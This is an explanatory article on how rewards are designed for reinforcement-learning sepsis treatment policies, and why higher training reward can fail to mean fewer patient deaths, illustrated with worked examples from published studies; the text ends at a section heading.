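# Judging learned treatment policies by patient outcomes rather than training reward

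## What are reward, return and outcome for a learned treatment policy?

A treatment policy is a rule that maps a patient's recorded condition to a treatment choice, such as a drug dose or a ventilator setting. Researchers can compute such a policy with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm searches for the decisions that produce the largest total numerical reward. A designer chooses the reward to represent a clinical goal, usually survival. The algorithm optimizes only this reward, so a policy can increase it without reducing deaths.

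Much of this research concerns sepsis, which *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. For example, a 68-year-old woman with pneumonia might reach intensive care with sepsis and a mean arterial pressure of 58 mmHg, below the traditional target of 65. The two main ways to raise it are intravenous fluid, which refills the circulation, and a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. Doctors usually give fluid first, until it brings no further improvement, and then a vasopressor if the shock persists, but they still dispute the right balance between the two. Her doctors must choose again every few hours as her condition changes.

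### The patient as a sequence of steps

Reinforcement learning divides her stay into time steps. At each step t she has a state sₜ, the summary of her condition that the algorithm receives, such as her blood pressure, laboratory values and age. The doctors take an action aₜ, here a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. A reward rₜ follows, and she moves to a new state. The algorithm cannot distinguish two patients who share a state, even if they looked different at the bedside.

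A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. The clinicians' policy is probabilistic because different doctors treat similar patients differently. A learned policy usually assigns one action to each state.

The return is the sum of the rewards over one patient's course. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. If the woman's record runs for 14 steps, numbered 0 to 13, her return is

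R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ¹³r₁₃

Suppose every reward is zero except the last, which is +100 because the patient survives. Her return is 88 with γ = 0.99 but about 1 with γ = 0.7. With γ = 0.7, her survival would have almost no effect on how an algorithm trained on that return learns to treat her in the first hours. Sun and Tang (2025) train with 0.99 in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.7 to emphasize immediate and short-term effects, and gives a reward at every step.

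Returns matter because a treatment can help now and harm later. A large volume of fluid may raise the woman's blood pressure by noon, then collect in her tissues and damage her organs over the following days. An algorithm that maximized only the next reward would keep giving fluid.

The value of a policy is the average return it would earn over a population of patients:

V(π) = E[R], with π choosing every treatment

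Many algorithms get at this through a finer quantity, Q(s, a), the average return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, set out the common learning rule, Q-learning. Each recorded step supplies a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′, and the algorithm nudges its current estimate of Q(s, a) towards

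r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state. At the woman's last step there is no next state, so the estimate for that step moves towards 100. On a later pass the estimate for the step before moves towards 99% of whatever the last one has become. After many passes over many patients, the news of who lived and who died has worked its way back to the first hours of treatment. The learned policy then picks, in each state, the action with the highest Q.

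### The standard sepsis set-up

Most studies pose the problem in nearly the same form, which comes largely from the AI Clinician, a system for dosing fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The records come from MIMIC-III, an open, anonymised database of more than 60,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the AI Clinician learned from 17,083 of these patients and sorted each four-hour block of a stay into one of 750 states.

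*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical version. Its cohort has 19,275 patients with a suspected infection and evidence of organ dysfunction. Each patient's record has 47 features (demographics, vital signs, laboratory results), with one value per feature for each four-hour interval. The usual measurements include the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which runs from 0 to 24 and is higher when more organs are failing. The outcome is death within 90 days of admission to intensive care.

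The action in each interval combines one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, which makes 25 choices. Gottesman and colleagues reserve the lowest level for no drug and split the remaining doses into quartiles, so that the levels depend on what doctors in the database happened to prescribe. Sun and Tang use fixed clinical boundaries instead. For a four-hour step they come to this:

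| Level | Fluid over 4 hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 or more | 0.45 or more |

If the woman receives 750 mL of fluid and no vasopressor before noon, her action is fluid level 2 and vasopressor level 0. The policy does not control antibiotics, surgery or anything else her doctors do.

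In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) concede that the four-hour step is coarse but defend it as a first trade-off between the data available and the ability to follow sudden changes. The four-hour step has remained common, and ten of the thirteen earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list use only that step.

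There is less agreement on the period over which to count deaths. In the same reply, Komorowski and colleagues explain that they chose 90-day survival because it matters to patients, and because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output in the short run can worsen survival later. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, count deaths in hospital instead, because too much else can happen to a patient in three months. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) counts deaths within 48 hours of the last recorded observation. The baseline death rates differ accordingly, at 21% for Gottesman and colleagues, 13.7% for Raghu and colleagues, and a little over 9% for the 48-hour count. The three cohorts also differ, so the choice of period may not explain all of the variation, but readers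 need to know which deaths were counted to interpret a claim that a policy "reduces mortality".

### Learning without trying anything

Reinforcement learning had its best-known early successes in games and simulated robotics. In a simulator, the algorithm can explore by trying actions. After each action, the simulator produces the next state and the reward. The only consequence of a disastrous choice is a low return, from which the algorithm learns to avoid that choice.

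Nobody can let an algorithm explore like this on the woman with pneumonia, so training is usually offline, meaning that the algorithm learns from previously collected data without collecting any more (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). For each four-hour interval, her record contains the one action her doctors took and what followed, but not what would have followed the other 24. To judge those, the algorithm has to use the records of similar patients who received different doses.

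Some treatment choices hardly appear in the records. Very few doctors leave a patient in deep shock untreated, for example, so the algorithm's estimate of what happens when they do is a guess. Such guesses are dangerous because the learning rule above uses the action with the highest estimate, even if that estimate is high by mistake. In a simulator, the algorithm could try the action and correct the estimate, but offline it can't, so the mistake can remain. Komorowski and colleagues restricted the AI Clinician to decisions that human clinicians made relatively often. This removes the worst of these guesses, but it also prevents the algorithm from finding good treatments that doctors rarely try.

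Researchers can also fit a simulator to the records and let the algorithm explore in the simulator. Its predictions are still guesses where the records contain little data.

The restriction applies to testing as well as training. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) rules out online evaluation of its sepsis policies because it would mean testing them on live patients.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

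A paper on a learned policy may report rewards, returns, values and death rates within a few paragraphs, though these come from different sources.

| Number | Where it comes from | Status before the policy has treated anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The designer's formula, applied to each recorded step | Known exactly for the recorded patients |
| Return during training | The algorithm's own running estimate for its policy | A prediction, visible while training runs |
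| Estimated value | A separate calculation from records after training | An estimate, with statistical error and possible bias |
| Share of patients who die | A count of patients whom the policy has treated | Unknown |

The return during training causes the most trouble because it means different things in a simulator and in a set of records. In a simulator, the policy acts and its return can be measured, at least in the simulated world. In offline training, the only measured returns come from the clinicians' policy. The training curve for the new policy usually shows the average of the algorithm's own Q estimates, called the direct Q-estimate, which is affected by every error in them.

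The estimated value comes from retrospective evaluation, also called off-policy evaluation, which estimates how the learned policy would have performed on recorded patients whom clinicians treated. However well researchers do this, the result is still an estimate, not an observation. Before the learned policy is used to treat patients, researchers can observe only the death rate under the clinicians' policy.

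Under some rewards the value converts neatly into a death rate. Let m be the share of patients who die. If survival earns +100 and death −100, with no discounting, then

V = 100(1 − m) − 100m = 100 − 200m

and a death rate of 21% gives a value of 58. Sun and Tang make the reading simpler still: survival earns 100, death earns 0, and they set γ to 1 when they evaluate. A value of 80 then means that 80% of patients survive to discharge or to the end of the recorded period, which is not the same as surviving 90 days.

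With discounting, a value no longer corresponds to a single death rate, because it also depends on how long treatment lasts. Gottesman and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.95 and an average course of 13 steps, where the same 21% death rate corresponds to a value of about 30. A value of 30 also fits a population in which nearly 30% die and the average course lasts only 6 steps, since the survivors' rewards arrive sooner and are discounted less.

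When the reward tracks organ failure or blood pressure at each step, no formula converts the return into a death rate. Researchers need further evidence linking the reward to survival before they can draw conclusions about deaths.

### Why sicker patients make treatment look harmful

Before any trial, all four numbers come from records in which doctors chose treatments mainly based on how ill the patient looked. Sicker patients receive more treatment and also die more often, and the resulting distortion is called confounding by indication.

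In a made-up example of 200 patients, half are sicker than the rest, and the doctors give a vasopressor mostly to the sicker half.

| | Vasopressor | No vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Less sick | 2 of 20 die (10%) | 12 of 80 die (15%) |
| Sicker | 48 of 80 die (60%) | 15 of 20 die (75%) |

The drug helps within each row. But in the column totals, 50 of the 100 treated patients die, compared with 27 of the 100 untreated patients, so the drug appears to nearly double the death rate.

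An algorithm whose state left out severity would have only those column totals to learn from. It would learn never to give the drug and would predict that 27% of patients die. If the patients within each row are otherwise alike, 45% would actually die under that policy (15 of the 100 less sick patients and 75 of the 100 sicker ones). Under the doctors' decisions, 77 of the 200 patients died, or 38.5%. Giving everyone the drug would have lowered the rate to 35%. With the ±100 reward, the algorithm's policy has a predicted value of 46 but a true value of 10, compared with 23 for the doctors.

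The figures are not extreme. In *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) simulated strong confounding by having 15% of patients with a 15% risk of death receive the treatment, compared with 85% of patients with a 75% risk.

One remedy is to include severity in the state, so that the algorithm compares patients within a row. This works only to the extent that the record captures what the doctors saw. A doctor may have started the drug because of a patient's grey face, a relative's account of the past week or a senior nurse's unease, without any of this being entered in the database. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm that the record contains every such factor, so people who know the disease have to argue that it does. They add that even a recorded factor can be lost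 when the researcher compresses a patient's history into a state.

Severity can also affect the reward. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, describes this for stroke, where a common reward is the patient's level of disability after three months. That level depends on both the drugs and how severe the stroke was when the patient arrived, so a policy's estimated value can include differences in severity as if they were effects of treatment.

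## How are rewards written to stand for a clinical goal?

A designer who wants a policy to save lives has to choose which events in a patient's record earn or lose points, and how many. Published rewards for sepsis draw mostly on survival, organ-failure scores, blood tests, blood pressure targets and estimates of the risk of death. When a reward combines several of these, the points also set the trade-offs between them, such as how much extra risk of death a better blood test result can offset.

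### Points for survival and death

The simplest design gives no reward until the end of the record. The AI Clinician received +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, and other studies use ±15 or ±50. If there are no other rewards, the choice among these numbers does not affect which policy is best, because it only multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The size matters once the designer adds other rewards.

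The points for death need more care if the algorithm discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a death at step 3 subtracts 97 points under the ±100 scheme and a death at step 13 subtracts 88. The algorithm therefore gains 9 points by delaying a death it cannot prevent. One of the rewards in *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) gives 1 for survival and 0 for death, so delaying a death does not change the total.

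A terminal reward is based on the outcome that patients care about, but it treats all survivors alike. The reward is the same for a patient who goes home healthy after a week as for one who leaves on dialysis after two months. Riachi and colleagues point out that such a reward doesn't account for secondary goals like a shorter stay or lower cost.

It also gives the algorithm very little to learn from. If the woman with pneumonia survives after 14 decisions, all 14 share one reward of +100, including any that harmed her. The algorithm must compare many patients to work out which decisions helped, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. Most designers respond by adding intermediate rewards.

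### Changes in organ failure and lactate

The best-known intermediate reward for sepsis comes from Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They chose two measurements as signs of a patient's overall health. One is the SOFA score. The other is lactate, a substance whose level in the blood rises when tissues run short of oxygen. At each four-hour step the reward is

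r = −0.025 × [1 if SOFA is unchanged and above 0, otherwise 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The tanh function maps any number to between −1 and 1, so lactate can change the reward by at most 2 points in one step. At the end of the record, survival earns +15 and death −15. Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of coefficients, aiming to keep the intermediate rewards from outweighing the final one. They capped the lactate term because the largest changes in lactate were far bigger than the average change.

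Suppose the woman's SOFA score falls from 9 to 7 in one step and her lactate falls from 4 to 3 mmol/L. The SOFA term earns 0.25 and the lactate term 1.52, for a total of 1.77. In this reward, a 1 mmol/L fall in lactate is worth about as much as a 12-point fall in SOFA, which is half of that score's 24-point range. It is also worth about as much as a 5-percentage-point cut in the risk of death, since the rewards for survival and death differ by 30 points and 5% of 30 is 1.5. Few doctors would accept a 5-point rise in the risk of death in exchange for that fall in lactate.

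Because of the cap, a sharp rise in lactate followed by a slow fall can increase the total reward. If a patient's lactate jumps by 4 in one step, the reward loses 2.0 points. If it then falls by 1 in each of the next four steps, the reward gains 6.1. Her lactate is back where it started, but the total reward is about 4 points higher than if her lactate had never changed.

SOFA is a coarse source of reward, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in their study of heparin dosing in surgical patients with sepsis. Platelet counts of 149 and 102 both score 1 point, while a count of 99 scores 2, so a trivial change can earn a reward when a much larger one does not. The researchers replace the score's steps with smooth curves. The score also depends partly on treatment. Its circulation component gives 1 point for low blood pressure but at least 3 for any dose of norepinephrine, the most common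 vasopressor. Starting that drug can therefore lower the algorithm's reward by 0.25 points before the drug has had any effect.

Later studies have kept the general form and changed the details. *medDreamer* (2025) uses the same three terms with weights chosen by clinicians. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) adds a penalty for the SOFA score itself as well as its change, centred on a score of 6 because mortality rises sharply above that. Raghu and colleagues describe their own reward as penalizing high scores, but the 0.025 penalty is the same whether a patient's score stays at 2 or at 15.

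The weights vary widely too. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* charges 0.3 for each added SOFA point and gives ±50 for survival or death at 28 days. Liu and colleagues charge a full point for each SOFA point and 15 for a death, with no bonus for survival. Dividing the SOFA weight by the gap between survival and death gives the rise in the risk of death that a one-point improvement in SOFA would offset, leaving discounting aside:

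| Study | Reward for one SOFA point | Gap between survival and death | Added risk of death that one SOFA point offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Optimizing Vital Signs* | 0.3 | 100 | 0.3 percentage points |
| Raghu and colleagues | 0.125 | 30 | 0.4 percentage points |
| Liu and colleagues | 1 | 15 | 6.7 percentage points |

All these rewards also leave out anything that doesn't affect SOFA or lactate during the recorded period. The records that Raghu and colleagues used end 48 hours after the onset of sepsis, so organ damage that appears on day five because of excess fluid can't affect the intermediate rewards.

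### Changes in the predicted risk of death

Another way to reward progress is to ask a statistical model how likely the patient is to die, and to pay for any fall in that likelihood. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a small neural network to predict death from a patient's current measurements. If p is the predicted risk before a step and p′ the risk after it, the reward is

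r = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p′ / (1 − p′))

If p is the probability of death, the odds of death are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Peng and colleagues used log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly narrow range. The rewards were between −3 and 3 across more than 186,000 recorded steps.

This design estimates from data how much each measurement matters, so no one has to guess how many SOFA points a unit of lactate is worth. But changes in log-odds are not proportional to the number of lives saved. A fall in the risk of death from 40% to 25% gives a reward of 0.69, and a fall from 4% to 2% gives 0.71, although the first would save 15 lives per 100 patients and the second would save 2.

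The reward also contains no term for death. A patient's death lowers the reward only to the extent that the predictor forecast it, and the predictor was right 73.1% of the time on test data. It was trained on patients whom doctors were treating, so it estimates the risk for patients with similar measurements under ordinary care. If a new policy improves a patient's measurements in a way that ordinary care rarely does, nobody knows whether the predicted fall in risk is real.

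### Blood pressure targets

Sepsis guidelines back the 65 mmHg target for mean arterial pressure, which makes it a natural candidate for a reward. Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri (2023), in *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the ±100 for survival and death and added a charge at every step with low pressure:

r = pressure − 65, if the pressure is below 65; otherwise 0

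The algorithm loses 7 points for each step the woman spends at 58 mmHg. Over many steps, such penalties can outweigh the 100 points for survival. A patient who spends 14 steps at 50 mmHg and survives has an undiscounted return of 100 − 210 = −110, which is lower than the −100 for a patient who dies with perfect pressure throughout.

Other papers set the blood pressure target differently. In *POPCORN* (2020), the reward falls below 65 mmHg, with changes in slope at 60 and 55. It allows lower pressure in patients who are producing enough urine, because doctors worry less about the exact pressure in those patients. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the full pressure reward anywhere from 65 to 80 mmHg, and subtracts from the reward for lactate and for high vasopressor doses, which can deprive the gut of blood. The reward used by Drudi and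 colleagues does not penalize dose, so reaching 65 mmHg earns the same reward however much drug it took.

*Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* (Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea outside sepsis, to 50,021 operations. Its outcome reward is +15 if the patient avoids acute kidney injury in the three days after surgery and −15 otherwise. Blood pressure under 65 mmHg, or more than 20% below the patient's own baseline, carries a fixed penalty of 1.75, so 64 mmHg is penalized as much as 40 mmHg.

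Adiyeke and colleagues also tried a reward meant to encourage stability, which gave +3 for normal pressure, −3 for abnormal pressure and −3 for sudden swings. They dropped it because higher returns went with more kidney injury and the policy matched doctors' decisions less closely. They could see the problem because they compared returns with the outcome.

### Rewards learned from discharge summaries

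For all the formulas so far, somebody had to choose what went into them. An algorithm can instead be shown pairs of patients, told which of the two had the better course, and left to infer a reward consistent with those judgments. Doctors have little time to compare thousands of pairs, so Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, took the comparisons from the discharge summaries that doctors had already written at the end of each hospital stay.

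A large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read the summaries and gave each patient's course a score:

| Score | Course described in the summary |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died after a rapid or potentially modifiable decline |
| 2 | Died after a long, largely irreversible illness |
| 3 | Survived with severe unresolved complications |
| 4 | Survived with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survived with good recovery |

The model also rated how relevant each summary was to sepsis treatment. Three clinicians scored 150 summaries independently, and the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

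Tan and colleagues then trained a neural network that assigns a reward to each combination of state and action. Let Rᵢ be the sum of those rewards over patient i's course. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into preferences, puts the probability that course i is better than course j at

P(i better than j) = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

If the two sums are equal the probability is 50%, and if Rᵢ is one point higher it is 73%. Training adjusts the network to reduce, over many pairs in which i has the higher score,

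w × ln(1 + exp(m − (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

together with a small penalty on large rewards. The margin m is the lead that the better course should have, and it grows with the gap between the two scores. The weight w is that gap multiplied by the two relevance ratings, so a vague summary counts for less. The result is a reward at every step, even though the language model only ever judged whole courses.

The learned reward tracks recovery better than the hand-written ones. Its correlation with days alive and free of organ support in the first week is 0.48, compared with 0.38 for a survival-only reward and 0.30 for a SOFA–lactate reward. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among patients and trained again, the correlations nearly disappeared, so the training procedure was not their source.

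The evidence for the resulting policy is weaker. Tan and colleagues measured how far doctors' doses differed from each policy's and related that distance to outcomes, adjusting for how ill patients were at the start. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement was associated with about 62% higher odds of death for the learned reward and 65% for the survival-only reward, so the two were nearly the same on mortality. The learned reward did better on organ support, where the same amount of disagreement was associated with 0.84 fewer days free of it. But confounding by indication could produce the same pattern, because a policy that favours low doses will disagree most with the doctors of patients who deteriorated. Adjusting for severity at the start does not remove a difference that developed later. Tan and colleagues present the results as associations, not effects.

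The learned reward still contains choices, but they are harder to see. The 1-to-5 scale ranks a slow death above a fast one. The summary covers the whole hospital stay, while the policy controls at most 72 hours of it, so early doses can get credit or blame for later events. Anything doctors did not think worth writing down has no effect on the score.

### Intermediate rewards that cancel out

Intermediate rewards are meant to help the algorithm reach the goal sooner, but they can replace that goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes researchers who trained a learner to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded progress towards a destination but did not penalise riding away from it, and the learner rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. The lactate term above has the same flaw, because the reward for a slow fall is larger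 than the penalty for a fast rise.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of intermediate reward that avoids this. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. The added reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping gives points for moving to a better state and takes the same points away for moving back, so going round in a circle earns nothing.

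As an example, a patient has three steps of treatment. The potential is minus her SOFA score, and it is 0 once the record ends. We set γ = 0.9 to keep the arithmetic short. Her scores at the start of the three steps are 10, 8 and 5 if she improves, and 10, 12 and 14 if she worsens.

| Step | Added reward if she improves | Added reward if she worsens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 × (−8) + 10 = 2.8 | 0.9 × (−12) + 10 = −0.8 |
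| 1 | 0.9 × (−5) + 8 = 3.5, discounted to 3.15 | 0.9 × (−14) + 12 = −0.6, discounted to −0.54 |
| 2 | 0 + 5 = 5, discounted to 4.05 | 0 + 14 = 14, discounted to 11.34 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

The totals are equal. Writing Φ₀, Φ₁ and Φ₂ for the potentials at the three steps and Φ₃ for the potential at the end, the sum is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The potentials in the middle cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once. Since Φ₃ is 0, only −Φ₀ is left, and that depends on how ill she was on arrival, which no policy can change. If the reward at the last step is +100 for survival and −100 for death, her return is 91 if she improves and survives, and −71 if she worsens and dies. Without the added rewards, the returns would be 81 and −81, so the difference is 162 in both cases.

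The added terms still help during training, because the algorithm receives 2.8 or −0.8 after the first step instead of waiting until the end. They don't change which action is best. Klassen's version of the proof shows that shaping turns each Q(s, a) into Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which subtracts the same amount from all 25 dose combinations in a given state. The ideal potential would be the value of the state under the best policy, but that is what the algorithm has to find. Riachi and colleagues suggest an estimate of the patient's risk of death as a practical substitute.

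The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The added reward must have exactly the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with the same γ that the algorithm uses for its returns.
- The potential must be a function of the state that the algorithm sees.
- In courses of finite length, every final state must have a potential of zero, whether the patient lived or died, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes.
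- The original reward must stay in place, because the guarantee only says that shaping preserves the best policy for that reward.

The third condition is easy to break by accident. If the designer had used the patient's last SOFA score to set the final potential, and that score had been 3 in the good course and 15 in the bad one, the added rewards would have totaled 7.8 and −0.9 respectively. A low SOFA score at the end of the record would then have become a goal in itself.

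Even when every condition holds, the theorem applies only to the policy an algorithm would find if it knew exactly how patients respond. When records are limited, the added reward can still change the learned policy, for better or worse. Riachi and colleagues add that no other form of extra reward can guarantee the same best policy unless more is known about how patients move between states.

### Which clinical rewards meet the conditions

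Few of the rewards above were built with this theorem in mind, though newer work such as *medR* (2026) starts from potential functions deliberately. Checking each one against the conditions gives this:

| Reward | Is the best policy for survival guaranteed to stay the same? |
|---|---|
| Survival and death only | Yes, since it adds nothing |
| SOFA and lactate (Raghu and colleagues) | No. Capped lactate changes do not cancel, and neither does the charge for an unchanged SOFA score |
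| SOFA change alone (Liu and colleagues; *Optimizing Vital Signs*) | No, though the form is close. The factor γ is missing and the final potential is not zero |
| Predicted log-odds (Peng and colleagues) | No. There is no survival reward to preserve |
| Pressure below 65 (Drudi and colleagues) | No. The charge depends on the level of pressure, so it accumulates with time |
| Discharge summaries (Tan and colleagues) | No. The learned reward replaces the survival reward |

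Riachi and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the SOFA–lactate and log-odds rewards. *Optimizing Vital Signs* also violates the second condition, because it rewards changes in SOFA but leaves SOFA out of the state.

If there is no discounting, the step-by-step changes in the log-odds reward cancel, leaving the patient's log-odds of death at the start minus her log-odds at the end. The algorithm therefore learns to make patients look as safe as possible at the last measurement. If Peng and colleagues had met the form and the zero-potential conditions without adding a survival reward, every policy would have earned the same total, and the algorithm would have had nothing to learn.

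A reward that fails the test is not necessarily bad. A hospital that wants shorter stays or less dialysis as well as fewer deaths needs a reward whose best policy differs from the survival-only one. The failure matters when the designer meant the extra terms only as hints. Drudi and colleagues count a reward as optimal if the resulting policy minimizes deaths, yet nothing in their formula ensures that the doses that best avoid low pressure also best avoid death. They mention critics who would put all the reward on mortality because any other term constrains the search for the best treatment, and reply that a single reward at the end makes it too hard to tell good decisions from bad ones.

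### How much the weights matter

If policies came out much the same under any sensible reward, these differences would be academic. They don't. Drudi and colleagues trained one policy with the pressure charge and one without, on the same 20,496 intensive-care stays, and compared what each recommended for patients whose pressure was low:

| Recommendation when pressure is low | Survival reward only | With pressure charge |
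|---|---|---|
| No fluid | 5.5% | 27.8% |
| Vasopressor at 0.08–0.20 µg per kg per minute | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Vasopressor at 0.20–0.45 | 12.6% | 23.0% |
| Vasopressor above 0.45 | 8.6% | 13.7% |

The survival-only policy also chose the largest fluid dose 48% of the time. Adding one term to the reward formula shifted treatment from fluid towards high-dose vasopressors. The doctors in the database gave these patients no vasopressor 67.3% of the time, so both policies differ greatly from practice.

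*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) reports a broader sensitivity analysis on 7,956 patients with sepsis. The baseline policy used the log-odds reward with one-hour steps. The analysis compared it with policies trained on a long-term reward, which was based on survival time and, for patients who lived at least a year, on the SOFA score at the end of the stay. A constant C set the balance between the two. For every value of C tested, the new policy gave high fluid doses more often than the baseline did. With C = 100, it chose the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time, compared with 13% for the baseline and 10% for doctors.

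Under that long-term reward, a patient who survives the year earns ln(1 + (24 − SOFA)/C), and a patient who dies earlier earns ln(1 + the fraction of the year survived). With C = 100, a survivor whose organs have fully recovered earns 0.22, while a patient who dies after six months earns 0.41. Unless the printed formula contains a mistake, a large C can reward death more than survival, and some of the change in treatment may come from that rather than from the longer horizon.

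Lu and colleagues trained each version five times from different random starting points. The recommended doses varied from run to run even when the reward stayed the same, and they varied more under the long-term rewards. A single comparison between two rewards can therefore mix the effect of the reward with random variation between training runs.

The largest test of reward weights is in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024), which used records of 1,118 admissions for severe COVID-19 in Dutch intensive care units. Its policies set two ventilator controls, the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. The intermediate reward was based on changes in how well the lungs took up oxygen and cleared carbon dioxide. The final reward combined death, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital.

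Nobody knew the right balance between the reward's two parts, so Roggeveen and colleagues trained models under six weightings, from 0.25 to 8. This produced 138,240 policies, of which 17,182 looked good on a retrospective evaluation that used the policy's own weighting. They then evaluated each of those 17,182 under the five weightings it had not trained on, and 44% failed.

This is strong evidence that a good score can depend on the weights, but it covers only scores, not doses. The weightings also span a 32-fold range, so the result does not show what a small adjustment would do. A model can also score well under every weighting and still be unsafe. One model did well under all six but was biased against a particular combination of moderately high pressure and high oxygen, which the researchers considered enough to disqualify it from clinical use.

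Agreement between scores can be as misleading as disagreement. *Identifying Decision Points* trained policies for 11,739 patients under three rewards, one based on blood pressure and urine output, one on the predicted probability of death and one on survival alone. All three policies earned similar estimated rewards and beat the doctors' policy. Lu and colleagues saw the same pattern among their repeated runs, where policies that recommended quite different vasopressor doses had nearly the same estimated value, so the estimates gave no basis for choosing between them.

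## Why can a policy earn more reward while patients fare no better?

A policy can earn more reward without helping patients even if the algorithm works perfectly and researchers know the policy's value exactly. In that case the fault lies in the reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort such faults into three types, and sepsis rewards contain all of them:

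| Type of fault | Meaning | Example from sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The reward covers the right goals but gives them the wrong relative importance | A small fall in lactate is worth as much as a 5-point cut in the risk of death |
| Ontological | The reward uses a different measurement to stand for the goal | Blood pressure stands for survival |
| Scope | The reward covers too short a period or too small an area | The record ends 48 hours after the onset of sepsis |

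### Two more deaths for a steadier blood pressure

Suppose survival earns +15 and death −15, and two policies each treat 100 patients. Policy A saves 80 of them and policy B saves 78. Their average returns, without discounting, are

A: (80 × 15 − 20 × 15) / 100 = 9.0

B: (78 × 15 − 22 × 15) / 100 = 8.4

The designer now adds a bonus of 0.05 for every step at which the patient's blood pressure is in range. Policy B keeps its patients in range for all 13 steps, which adds 13 × 0.05 = 0.65 to its return and brings the total to 9.05. Policy A's patients never reach the range, so its return stays the same. An algorithm that maximizes the return therefore selects B, even though two more patients die under B than under A.

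The bonus looks harmless because the gap between survival and death is 600 times as large. But every patient collects the bonus at every step, while the choice of policy changes the number of survivors by only 2 in 100. Saving those two is worth 2% of 30 points, or 0.6 per patient. In general, the policy with more deaths comes out ahead when

steps in range × bonus per step > 30 × difference in death rate

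where the left side counts only the extra steps in range that this policy achieves. If A's patients were in range for just two steps, A would total 9.1 and come out ahead again.

The length of a step matters too. If the designer halves the step from four hours to two and leaves the bonus at 0.05, B's patients collect the bonus 26 times and gain 1.3 points. That offsets 4.3 deaths per 100 patients, up from 2.2, although the reward formula is the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, list misjudging how small rewards add up among the main reasons why policies score well but behave badly.

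A bonus at every step also favours a patient who stays stable over one who recovers. If the record ends when the patient leaves intensive care, a woman who recovers in 6 steps earns at most 15.30, while a woman who stays for 13 steps with a steady pressure and then survives earns 15.65. Adiyeke and colleagues tried and dropped a stability reward of this form, which gave +3 for each step at normal pressure. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because it rewards improvement and gives nothing extra for a longer stay.

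### Four trials in which a better measurement did not mean fewer deaths

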